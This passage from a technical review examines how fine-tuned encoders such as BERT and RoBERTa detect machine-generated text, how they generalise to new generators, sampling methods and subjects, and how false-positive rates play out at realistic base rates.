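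The researchers cut the texts to ten lengths, from 2 to 192 tokens. They also compared texts that GPT-2 generated without a prompt to texts it generated from a single human-written token. They fine-tuned a separate BERT-large for each of the 60 combinations.

The table gives the accuracies, now of historical interest, for 192-token texts that begin with a human token.

| Method | Top-40 (%) | Nucleus (%) | Plain (%) |
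|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT-large | 88 | 81 | 79 |
| Word counts | 79 | 60 | 59 |
| Total probability under GPT-2 | 61 | 63 | 65 |
| Trained human raters | 64 | 77 | 71 |

#### Ninety per cent accuracy from two tokens

When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt using top-40 sampling, BERT was about 90% accurate on excerpts of only two tokens, because every machine text began with one of the same 40 tokens, while human texts began with a much wider range. Suppose 20% of human texts also begin with one of the 40. A detector that flags exactly these openings would correctly classify all the machine texts and 80% of the human texts, for an accuracy of 90%.

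Starting the text with a single human-written token reduced accuracy on two-token excerpts to about 65%, because the 40 most likely words then depended on that token. The other sampling rules restricted the opening word less. Nucleus sampling, for example, allowed 3,075 candidates. For nucleus and plain sampling without a prompt, accuracy rose from about 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on the longest.

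#### Why the text that fools people is easy to detect

Top-40 text was the hardest of the three kinds for people to recognise as machine-generated and the easiest for BERT. When a model samples from its full vocabulary, an odd word can lead to contradictions and nonsensical phrases, which readers notice. Top-40 sampling prevents most of these errors, but it makes common words more frequent, a change that readers rarely notice and a classifier detects easily.

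Ippolito and colleagues looked at the first token GPT-2 generated in each text. Under top-40 sampling, the 500 most common tokens accounted for 80% of cases. In human text, it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share.

The word-count detector also did much better on top-40 text than on nucleus or plain text. BERT beat it by 9 points on top-40 text and by about 20 points on the other two, so BERT must have used more than word frequencies to detect those.

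The raters were university students who had first discussed ten examples as a group. Untrained online workers did no better than chance. The students did somewhat better on text from nucleus sampling than on text from plain sampling, but they judged only 50 machine passages per sampling rule, so the difference may be due to chance. Ippolito and colleagues treat the two kinds of text as equally difficult.

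#### What each detector had learned

The researchers also tested each detector on text from the other sampling rules. They report accuracy and the average probability that the detector gave to "machine". Every test set used the same human texts, so readers can use these two figures to estimate what share of each kind of text a detector flagged.

If a detector flags a share a of human texts and a share b of machine texts, its accuracy is (1 − a + b)/2. If most of its outputs are close to 0 or 1, their average is about (a + b)/2. The detector trained on top-40 text was 43.8% accurate on plain samples, with an average output of 14.5%. So a − b is 0.124 and a + b is 0.29, which gives a = 0.21 and b = 0.08. The same calculation for the other tests gives these estimates:

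| Training text | Human flagged (%) | Top-40 flagged (%) | Nucleus flagged (%) | Plain flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-40 | 21 | 100 | 35 | 8 |
| Nucleus | 20 | 78 | 83 | 77 |
| Plain | 7–10 | 5 | 36 | 70 |

The estimated false-positive rate for the detector trained on top-40 text is 21% in all three tests, which suggests that the method works. But the estimates conflict with a caption in the paper, according to which this detector missed machine text more often than it flagged human text.

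The detector trained on top-40 text flagged plain machine text less often than human text. It had apparently learned to treat an excess of common words as a sign of machine text, whereas plain sampling from GPT-2 tends to produce too many rare words. Facebook's detector similarly rated random text as more human than human writing. Training on plain samples produced roughly the opposite bias. Nucleus sampling falls between these extremes, and a detector trained on it caught at least 77% of each of the three kinds of machine text.

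### Word probabilities without fine-tuning

BERT can also help detect machine-generated text without fine-tuning. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) describes a tool that colours each word of a text according to how predictable it is. One version uses the smallest GPT-2 to rank the vocabulary based on the preceding words. The other hides each word in turn and uses BERT to rank the candidates based on the 30 words on either side.

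The colour of each word shows whether it is among the top 10 candidates, the top 100, the top 1,000 or none of these. Most words in machine text should fall in the top groups, because generators usually draw from the most likely words. With the colours, 35 students improved from 54% to 72% accuracy at telling real texts from fake ones.

Gehrmann and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the share of words in each group. They used 50 texts from each of six sources. The machine texts came from GPT-2 with two sampling settings and from a *Washington Post* system that wrote reports on sport and elections. The human texts came from children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. They trained on four sources at a time and tested on the other two. The AUROCs were:

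| Feature | From GPT-2 | From BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words | 0.71 ± 0.25 | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| Share of words in each rank group | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.09 |

A regression on word counts reached 0.63. The results for BERT and GPT-2 are too close to separate with so few texts, so context from both sides brought no visible benefit. Human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts did, but the ratio was only 1.7 for words outside BERT's top 100. One likely reason is that most of the machine texts came from a larger GPT-2, which ranks words more like the smaller GPT-2 than like BERT. This gives some support to the Grover team's argument for matching the generator when a detector uses word probabilities directly.

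Ippolito and colleagues retested the idea with GPT-2's rankings and got AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.56, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for fine-tuned BERT on the same texts. They attribute the drop to their human texts, which resembled GPT-2's training data and were therefore harder to tell apart from its output than children's books or scientific abstracts would be.

That explanation does not fully account for the results on the top-40 texts. Apart from the opening token, no word in them should rank below 40th on the generator's list, whereas almost every human text of that length contains words that rank below 100th, so the rank groups should have separated the texts almost perfectly. The ranks in the retest were probably not the ones GPT-2 used to generate the texts, perhaps because the software split or cut the texts differently. The retest therefore probably understates how well word probabilities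 can identify generated text.

These methods share a weakness with the fine-tuned detectors. In *Human or Machine*, Cano and Bojar (2020) proposed a similar score and warned that ungrammatical words could easily fool it. A score that treats improbable words as a sign of human writing will also rate garbled text as human.

### Features inside the encoder

Fine-tuning can change every layer, so you can't tell from a fine-tuned detector which of its features came from pretraining. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, kept BERT-base unchanged and trained only a logistic regression on the first-position vectors from all 12 layers, a total of 9,216 numbers per text. The texts came from RAID, a public benchmark with 11 generators, six of which they studied in detail.

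With 3,750 human and 3,750 machine texts per generator, accuracy ranged from 90.5% for Cohere's model to 98.8% for GPT-4. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* included no such test. Cloze pretraining evidently leaves BERT with features that separate human from machine text, even though its pretraining text contained little or no output from these generators. It is unclear how much pretraining added, because the study includes neither a BERT with random weights nor a word-count baseline.

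Blicharz and Grunwald then added a penalty that pushes most of the regression's weights to exactly zero. Depending on the generator, between 45 and 62 of the 9,216 features kept nonzero weights in at least 12 of 15 runs. A classifier using only these features was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate. But replacing them with their average values in the full classifier lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 points for five of the generators and by 1.06 points for Cohere's. Many other features evidently carry the same information.

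The selected features differed greatly between generators. GPT-2 and MPT, the two models without instruction tuning, shared 12 of 100 features, and each shared almost none with any of the four instruction-tuned models. Only 17 features were selected for three or more generators. This suggests that a detector relies mostly on generator-specific traces. However, the penalty may exaggerate the differences because, when several features carry the same information, it tends to keep only one, which may differ between generators.

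However, when the researchers trained the full classifier on all but one family of generators and tested it on the missing family, its accuracy was between 88.6% and 99.7%. With only the selected features, accuracy was between 76.3% and 93.7%. BERT's features must therefore contain a good deal of information that applies to more than one family, at least when the kinds of writing stay the same.

Little is yet known about what the selected features measure. The most heavily weighted ones correlate moderately with simple text statistics (absolute values of 0.41 to 0.54), but the sign of the correlation changes from one generator to another, so no single property of the wording explains them.

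Blicharz and Grunwald also copied the selected features from machine texts into human texts, which changed the label in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, about ten times as often as copying random features did. They conclude that the selected features are sufficient to drive the classifier's predictions. That conclusion is too strong, because more than 90% of labels stayed the same. They also made the edit after BERT had finished processing the text, so it shows how the classifier weighs the features, not how BERT computes or uses them.

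Studies of fine-tuned detectors have found features that reflect the training data more than authorship. Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, call these "confounding neurons". According to Blicharz and Grunwald, they suppressed such neurons in a fine-tuned BERT to improve its accuracy on unfamiliar text. Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, removed part of the space of text vectors for a similar purpose. If a detector becomes more accurate on new text when some features are removed, those features were probably tied to the original dataset.

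### When style passes for origin

A detector that has learned the style of its training texts may flag people for writing in the wrong style. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service. Most were academic papers or application essays. The researchers had each original and a native speaker's edit of it, so they could vary the language while keeping the author and content the same. About 105,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use.

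One of the detectors was the smaller of OpenAI's two 2019 RoBERTa models, trained on GPT-2's output. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 93.1% of the originals from before ChatGPT and 93.9% of the edited versions. Another table in the paper gives 92.7% and 94.4% for the same period. On OpenAI's own test data, a detector with the reported 95% accuracy could have flagged at most about 10% of human texts.

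The formal style or subject matter of the manuscripts is more likely to be the main cause than language errors, since the rate rose slightly after the errors were corrected. Park and colleagues did not test manuscripts by native speakers, so their figures don't show whether the rate is higher for non-native writers than for others.

Cloze pretraining can't be the main cause either. The detector released with the MAGE collection is also a fine-tuned relative of RoBERTa, but it was trained on much more varied data. It flagged 16.7% of the same originals and 7.6% of the edited versions. The two encoders' flag rates on the same human writing differ by more than 75 percentage points, and editing moved those rates in opposite directions.

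The 93% figure calls for some caution because the study contains no machine-written texts. A detector that flagged almost everything would give the same result, and so would one with its "human" and "machine" outputs accidentally swapped. A sample of GPT-2 text would have ruled out both possibilities.

If the figure is right, the Facebook explanation has limits, because a detector that labels everything unlike its generator's output as human should have cleared most of these manuscripts. Other encoders also mistake human text for machine text. The RoBERTa that Baidya and colleagues trained on HC3, for example, wrongly flagged many of the human answers in ELI5. It may have learned some peculiarity of HC3's human texts, such as their formatting, and treated its absence as a sign of machine authorship, which the symmetrical loss also allows.

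## Detection of new generators, sampling methods and subjects

Someone who checks an essay usually doesn't know which model might have generated it or with which sampling method. The essay's subject may also be missing from the detector's training data. An advantage on an in-domain test is therefore of little practical use unless it holds for new generators, sampling methods and subjects.

### Facebook's detectors on unseen generators

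Bakhtin and colleagues trained both of Facebook's Transformers on text from the study's usual generator, which has 203 million parameters, and then tested them on text from three generators not used in training. Two were GPT-2 models of different sizes, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, and the third was a much larger model that the Facebook group had trained on CCNews. The first row gives the in-domain results for comparison.

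| Generator | Generator's training text | Left-to-right detector (%) | Bidirectional detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual generator, 203 million parameters | CCNews | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Web pages | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | Web pages | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Larger Facebook generator, 1.4 billion | CCNews | 65.4 | 64.7 |

The bidirectional detector's lead shrinks from 5.6 points to 3.8 on the small GPT-2 and disappears on the two larger generators. The bidirectional detector had 75% more parameters than the left-to-right detector, so one of equal size might have done even worse.

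Even the 3.8-point lead may be partly due to chance, because accuracy on new text can vary a lot between training runs. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that three runs of one detector, differing only in the random seed, were up to 10.7 points apart on a hidden test. That test measured the share of machine text caught at a 1% false-positive rate, which probably varies more than accuracy does. Facebook reported only one run per detector, so its results don't show how much accuracy varied between runs.

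In the last row of the table, the subject is still news and the main change is a generator seven times as large. With this change, the bidirectional detector dropped 29 points and the left-to-right one 23. The bidirectional detector may have dropped further because it had learned more of the small generator's particular mistakes, which the larger generator did not make.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the bidirectional detector on GPT-2 texts written without a human opening. They trained one version only on their own three collections, and another on text from the smallest GPT-2. They compared both with OpenAI's word-count classifier, which was trained separately on each kind of text in the table.

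| GPT-2 size and sampling | Encoder, no GPT-2 text in training (%) | Encoder, trained on the smallest GPT-2 (%) | Word counts, trained on the same kind of text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, top-40 | 93.3 | – | 96.8 |
| 124 million, plain | 66.0 | – | 88.3 |
| 355 million, top-40 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| 355 million, plain | 55.1 | 97.4 | 88.9 |
| 774 million, top-40 | 83.9 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
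| 774 million, plain | 64.0 | 96.0 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 billion, top-40 | 79.2 | 90.2 | 94.4 |
| 1.5 billion, plain | 61.3 | 91.8 | 77.3 |

OpenAI's notes give slightly lower word-count figures for the largest model, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison. The encoder did worse than word counts in every row when its training data included no GPT-2 text. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that matching the domain of the training data matters more than having a complex model.

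That conclusion is reasonable if "domain" covers everything about the training data. The word-count classifier's training data matched the test data in generator, sampling rule and subjects, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered most.

The encoder without GPT-2 training scored 18 to 33 points lower on plain samples than on top-40 samples. One would expect this gap from a detector trained on top-k text, so it suggests that the training passages came from top-10 sampling, as the 2019 version of the study describes.

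### OpenAI's twelve detectors

OpenAI tested the effect of sampling more systematically. Solaiman and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-large detector on each of twelve kinds of GPT-2 text, covering four model sizes and three sampling rules, and tested every detector on all twelve. These are the accuracies for text from the 774-million-parameter model:

| Training text | Tested on plain (%) | Tested on top-40 (%) | Tested on nucleus (%) |
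|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.2 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| Top-40 | 50.6 | 99.3 | 77.8 |
| Nucleus | 96.1 | 98.0 | 97.9 |

The top-40 detector's 50.6% accuracy on plain samples means that it missed nearly all of them. It was 99.3% accurate on top-40 samples, so it flagged at most 1.4% of human texts as machine-generated. If both tests used the same human texts, it caught at most 2.6% of the plain samples.

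Nucleus samples made the best training data, probably because they were more varied. OpenAI drew p at random between 0.8 and 1, so the nucleus detector learned from text with many degrees of truncation, while each of the other detectors learned from text sampled at a single setting.

The size of the generator also mattered. A detector trained on nucleus samples from the smallest GPT-2 scored 99.3% on that model's text and 79.3% on the largest model's. One trained on nucleus samples from the largest GPT-2 scored between 94.4% and 97.1% on all twelve kinds of text.

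The test is easier than detecting text from an unrelated generator, because the four sizes of GPT-2 share a design and a training set, and the human texts always came from the same collection of web pages. It includes no left-to-right detectors, so it can't show whether they generalize better or worse than encoders.

Bakhtin and colleagues' detector and OpenAI's did about equally well when trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 and tested on top-40 text from the largest. Bakhtin and colleagues' scored 90.2%, and OpenAI's detector for top-40 text scored 89.5%. In their 2020 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues say that their detector generalises better, but they compare its score with 79.3%, which is OpenAI's result for nucleus samples.

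#### Mixed samples and mixed lengths

Training on a mixture of sampling methods improved OpenAI's detector on text from other sampling methods and from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Replacing some of the training words with an "unknown" symbol also helped a little. Solaiman and colleagues give no figures for either change.

Varying the length of the training texts also improved detection of short texts. In early tests on HC3, from 2023, a RoBERTa trained on whole ChatGPT answers had an F1 score of 99.8 on whole answers but 81.9 on single sentences. One trained on single sentences scored 98.4 on sentences and 99.4 on whole answers.

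The same tests included a regression on how highly GPT-2 ranked each word. When trained on whole answers, it scored 98.3 on whole answers and 71.6 on sentences. Training it on sentences raised the sentence score only to 88.2. The encoder scored higher on short text, but the regression used just four numbers per passage, so its lower scores are weak evidence about left-to-right networks in general.

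### New subjects and new generators

Studies that change the subject and the generator separately can show which change lowers a detector's accuracy more. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* includes such a test on FAID, a collection of academic texts written by people, by models or by both. A plain fine-tuned RoBERTa-base had to assign each text to one of these three classes. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on a separate set of labelled texts of the new kind.

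| Test text | Accuracy (%) | After further training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject and generators | 93.7 | – |
| New generator | 92.7 | – |
| New subject | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| New subject and new generator | 67.7 | 88.2 |

Detection scores fell by 21 points on a new subject but by only one point on a new generator. The same paper found that RoBERTa recognised machine-written peer reviews extremely well, even though two of the five generators in the test were missing from its training data.

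Facebook's left-to-right detector also did worse on new subjects than on new generators. Trained on fiction, it scored 91.7% on fiction, 63.5% on news and 59.1% on Wikipedia text. When it was trained on text from a Transformer and tested on text from a convolutional network, or the reverse, with both generators trained on Wikipedia, it scored only 6 to 7 points lower than a detector trained on the generator being tested.

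These losses are much smaller than the one on Facebook's 1.4-billion-parameter generator. A plausible explanation is that detection suffers little when the new generator writes about as well as the old one. The convolutional network and the small Transformer had similar perplexities (35.4 and 33.5), whereas the 1.4-billion-parameter model was much larger than the generator that had supplied the training text.

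#### Five unseen chat models

In the 2026 benchmark, Baidya and colleagues took the versions of their five encoders trained on HC3's ChatGPT answers and tested them on 200 answers per dataset from each of five other models: TinyLlama 1.1B, Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B.

RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.976 to 0.993 across the five models that wrote the machine answers when the questions and human answers came from HC3. It was 0.858 when they came from ELI5 and Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote the machine answers. On ELI5, ELECTRA was the steadiest encoder, with AUROCs of 0.910 to 0.968, while DeBERTa-v3 was close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.499 to 0.607.

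The change is clearer in the false-positive rates. With the threshold set in each test to catch 95% of machine-generated answers, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 3% of human answers when tested on Llama 3.1 and HC3 questions, but 41% when tested on Qwen2.5 1.5B and ELI5 questions. In the second test, BERT wrongly flagged 37% and DistilBERT 44.5%.

Baidya and colleagues expected a generator to be harder to detect the more its text differed from ChatGPT's. They measured the difference using DeBERTa's vectors and found, if anything, the opposite. The two Qwen models were the closest to ChatGPT by most measures, yet they often caused the largest drops in detector performance. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, so this distance is a poor guide to how well a detector will do.

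The benchmark did not include a fine-tuned decoder in this test. Decoders beat encoders on unfamiliar text in Pangram's comparison and in the Chinese study, but the decoders were also much larger.

### Whether broader training data is enough

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that these results arose because the detectors were trained on too narrow a range of text. Their left-to-right detector, trained on all three collections, did about as well on each one as a detector trained on that collection alone, or better.

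But the combined training data included the collection that supplied the test. The better check is to leave that collection out:

| Test collection | Best single other collection (%) | Both other collections (%) | All three collections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 70.9 | 73.5 | 90.4 |
| CCNews | 73.6 | 73.6 | 88.5 |
| Wikitext | 65.5 | 68.3 | 80.9 |

Adding a second unrelated collection to the training data raised accuracy by at most 3 points over the better of the two alone, while adding one that covered the test material raised it by 13 to 17. In this experiment, accuracy recovered mainly because of that coverage, and variety in the training data contributed little.

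*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* supports the same conclusion for newer generators. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on each of four benchmarks and tested each resulting model on all four. The benchmarks were FAID, MAGE, a set of peer reviews, and MIRAGE, which covers five kinds of text and 17 generators. The table gives the percentage of machine text detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

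| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

MAGE has the most varied training data, but the detector trained on it did worse on peer reviews than those trained on FAID and MIRAGE. The MIRAGE detector was trained on only 1,000 texts, half of them human texts that GPT-3.5 had polished, yet it detected 89.1% of the machine-written reviews. Similarity between the training and test data evidently matters more than variety in the training data.

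Detectors trained on several pooled benchmarks did better on an omitted benchmark than detectors with no fine-tuning for the task, but their results stayed far below in-domain ones. The main problem was mislabeled human text. When trained without one of MAGE's ten kinds of text, the detector often labeled human texts of that kind as machine-generated with near certainty.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. In the 2026 benchmark, the MIRAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine text at the strict threshold.

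The FAID results suggest that someone who knows where a detector will be used should first collect labelled examples from that setting. Broad data is still useful, because a larger collection is more likely to include text similar to what is being checked.

### What carries over from pretraining

Training data strongly affect how a detector performs on new text, but Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that most of what a detector can use on a new generator was already in the network after pretraining, before any fine-tuning.

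Smirnov mainly studied ELECTRA. After full fine-tuning, it had an AUROC of 0.831 on generators missing from its training data. A linear classifier on the vectors of an ELECTRA model that had not been fine-tuned reached 0.752. Guessing scores 0.5, so the linear classifier achieved 76% of the fine-tuned model's gain over guessing (0.252 of 0.331).

Smirnov argues that these vectors already reflect how typical a text is, or roughly how easily a language model could predict it. According to Smirnov, fine-tuning makes the detector rely more on typicality and adds traces of the training generators, which don't carry over to new ones. To test this, Smirnov compared human and machine texts that were equally typical according to ELECTRA's vectors. AUROC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58, but on a familiar kind of text it stayed at 0.99.

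This is evidence for pretraining in general, but not for the cloze task in particular. ELECTRA's pretraining task was replaced-token detection, and Smirnov found a similar direction in the vectors of nine decoders with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, that direction separated each decoder's own text from human text with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99.

Careful human prose is also typical, so a detector can mistake it for machine-generated text. At a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged 40% of formal essays by students writing in their native language. At the default threshold, it flagged 70%, a RoBERTa detector 67% and a DeBERTa detector 73%, so the choice of pretraining task made little difference here.

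Smirnov concludes that no detector can keep its ability to recognise new generators without also flagging formal writing. The experiments support this only for the training methods and corrections that Smirnov tried.

#### Encoders against untrained methods

If machine-generated text differs from human text mainly in how typical it is, a method that measures predictability directly might detect it as well as a fine-tuned encoder. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, compares the log-probability of each word in a text with the average log-probability of the words a language model would have sampled in the same place.

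In the earlier example, the generator's probabilities after "my dog is" were 0.4 for "barking", 0.3 for "asleep", 0.15 for "old", 0.1 for "hairy" and 0.05 for "purple". The average log-probability, weighted by these probabilities, is −1.39. The log-probability of "barking" is −0.92, which is 0.47 above the average and so counts towards machine authorship. The log-probability of "hairy" is −2.30, which is 0.91 below the average and so counts towards human authorship. Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences and divides the total by how much it would normally vary.

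Binoculars uses two language models. It divides a measure of how surprising the text is to the first model by a measure of how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first. This division adjusts for the fact that some passages are harder to predict than others, whoever wrote them.

Lekkala and colleagues compared their fine-tuned ModernBERT with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. ModernBERT was 99.5% accurate, Binoculars 72.2%, and Fast-DetectGPT 96.4% or 85.8%, depending on which language model it used. The researchers describe ModernBERT's result as strong generalisation, but the test was in-domain because they had trained the model on the same dataset, with the same four generators.

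The accuracies also seem to come from tests with different proportions of human and machine text. ModernBERT's accuracy is the plain average of its scores on human and machine text, as it would be on a test with equal amounts of each. The figures for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are consistent with a test that was 80% machine text. On a balanced test, Binoculars would have scored about 79% and the better version of Fast-DetectGPT about 95%. ModernBERT would still have had the highest accuracy, but by a smaller margin.

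Smirnov's comparison is more useful here because it includes unseen generators. A classifier trained on the vectors of an unmodified encoder, with about 25 labelled examples per class, performed about as well as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. It matched or beat Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Its AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.831 for the fully fine-tuned detector, but full fine-tuning did better on four of five architectures when both methods had the same training data.

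One clear advantage of the untrained methods was that they were no more likely to rate formal human writing as machine-like than informal writing. Simpler scores based only on how probable a text is tended to rate formal writing as more machine-like.

### Text from recent models

Few tests of plain fine-tuned encoders include generators from 2026, but one result on a withheld family of models is encouraging. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* tested a version of its detector trained only on text from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA. On 11,658 texts, half by Claude and half by people, this version caught all the Claude texts and wrongly flagged 3.07% of the human ones, for an accuracy of 98.5%. The human texts were ordinary web pages. If the training set drew on the same collection, only the generator changed, which was also the easier kind of change in the FAID test.

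Other recent results are less reassuring. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) tested several methods on text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, none of them used in training. The paper's own method, which examines how sentences follow one another, was 89.5% accurate on Claude's text, 92.3% on Gemini's and 68.9% on GPT-5's. Given its false-positive rate of 0.66%, it caught only about 38% of GPT-5's texts if the test had equal numbers of human and machine texts. Two other trained detectors stayed below 62% accuracy on all three models.

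A detector's training data affects which recent model's texts it misses most often. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compared two classifiers built on measured features of a text. One missed 23.3% of GPT-5.2's texts and 0.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's, while the other, trained on a different collection, missed 3.4% of GPT-5.2's and 18.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The test had no human texts, so a classifier that flags more texts overall would score better, but that can't explain why the harder model to detect differed between the two classifiers.

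Newer generators also seem to be harder to detect on average. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested chat models as detectors. Their mean accuracy was 80% on text from Llama 3.3 70B and 72.8% on text from Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest generator in the study. Newer chat models were much better detectors than older ones, so how hard a text is to detect depends partly on the detector.

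These three studies show that methods that work well on older text can fail on recent text. They don't compare a plain fine-tuned encoder with a left-to-right network of similar size, so they don't show whether cloze pretraining gives any protection.

#### Shared tasks

In a shared task, organisers keep the test data hidden so developers can't adjust their detectors to it. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes one such competition to separate human from machine text. Its organisers call detection across different kinds of text a continuing challenge. They also include machine text altered to escape detection, which generally lowers accuracy further.

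*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a detector that uses 44 general features, such as the variety of words, and leaves out any tied to one generator or genre. In the team's earlier work on a related task, features designed to recognise particular generators separated the training texts very well but were never triggered by texts from another domain. Measures of vocabulary and of how well a text compresses still gave usable values there. Using only general features is expected to lower accuracy on familiar text, but it is meant to make the drop on the hidden test smaller.

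### What a false-positive rate means in practice

All these changes do more harm when machine-written texts are rare. If a share π of texts is machine-written, and a detector catches a share t of them and wrongly flags a share f of human texts, then the share of its flags that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In Schnell's example, 100 of 10,000 texts were machine-written, and most flags were wrong. The table applies the formula to the same mixture for four results, using each test's false-positive rate and catch rate.

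| Detector and test | Human texts flagged (%) | Machine texts caught (%) | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, familiar peer reviews | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| *DeBERTa-Sentinel*, Claude's text | 3.07 | 100 | 100 | 304 | 25% |
| RoBERTa trained on MAGE, tested on FAID | 1 | 3.8 | 4 | 99 | 4% |
| Smirnov's ELECTRA, new generators and formal writing | 69 | 90 | 90 | 6,831 | 1.3% |

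*DeBERTa-Sentinel* catches every machine-written text in this example, but three quarters of the texts it flags were written by people. For half the flags to be correct, a detector that catches every machine-written text can wrongly flag at most about 1% of human-written ones. In the last row, a flag is almost worthless because it raises the chance that a text is machine-written only from 1% to 1.3%.

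The rates for the two RoBERTa detectors are also too favorable, because the researchers set the threshold using the labels of the test texts. Someone applying a detector to a new subject has to keep the old threshold or first collect human texts on that subject. With the old threshold, the false-positive rate can be far above the reported one. The RoBERTa that Baidya and colleagues trained on HC3 wrongly flagged about 40% of the human answers in ELI5. At that rate, there would be about 4,000 wrong flags and at most 100 correct ones.
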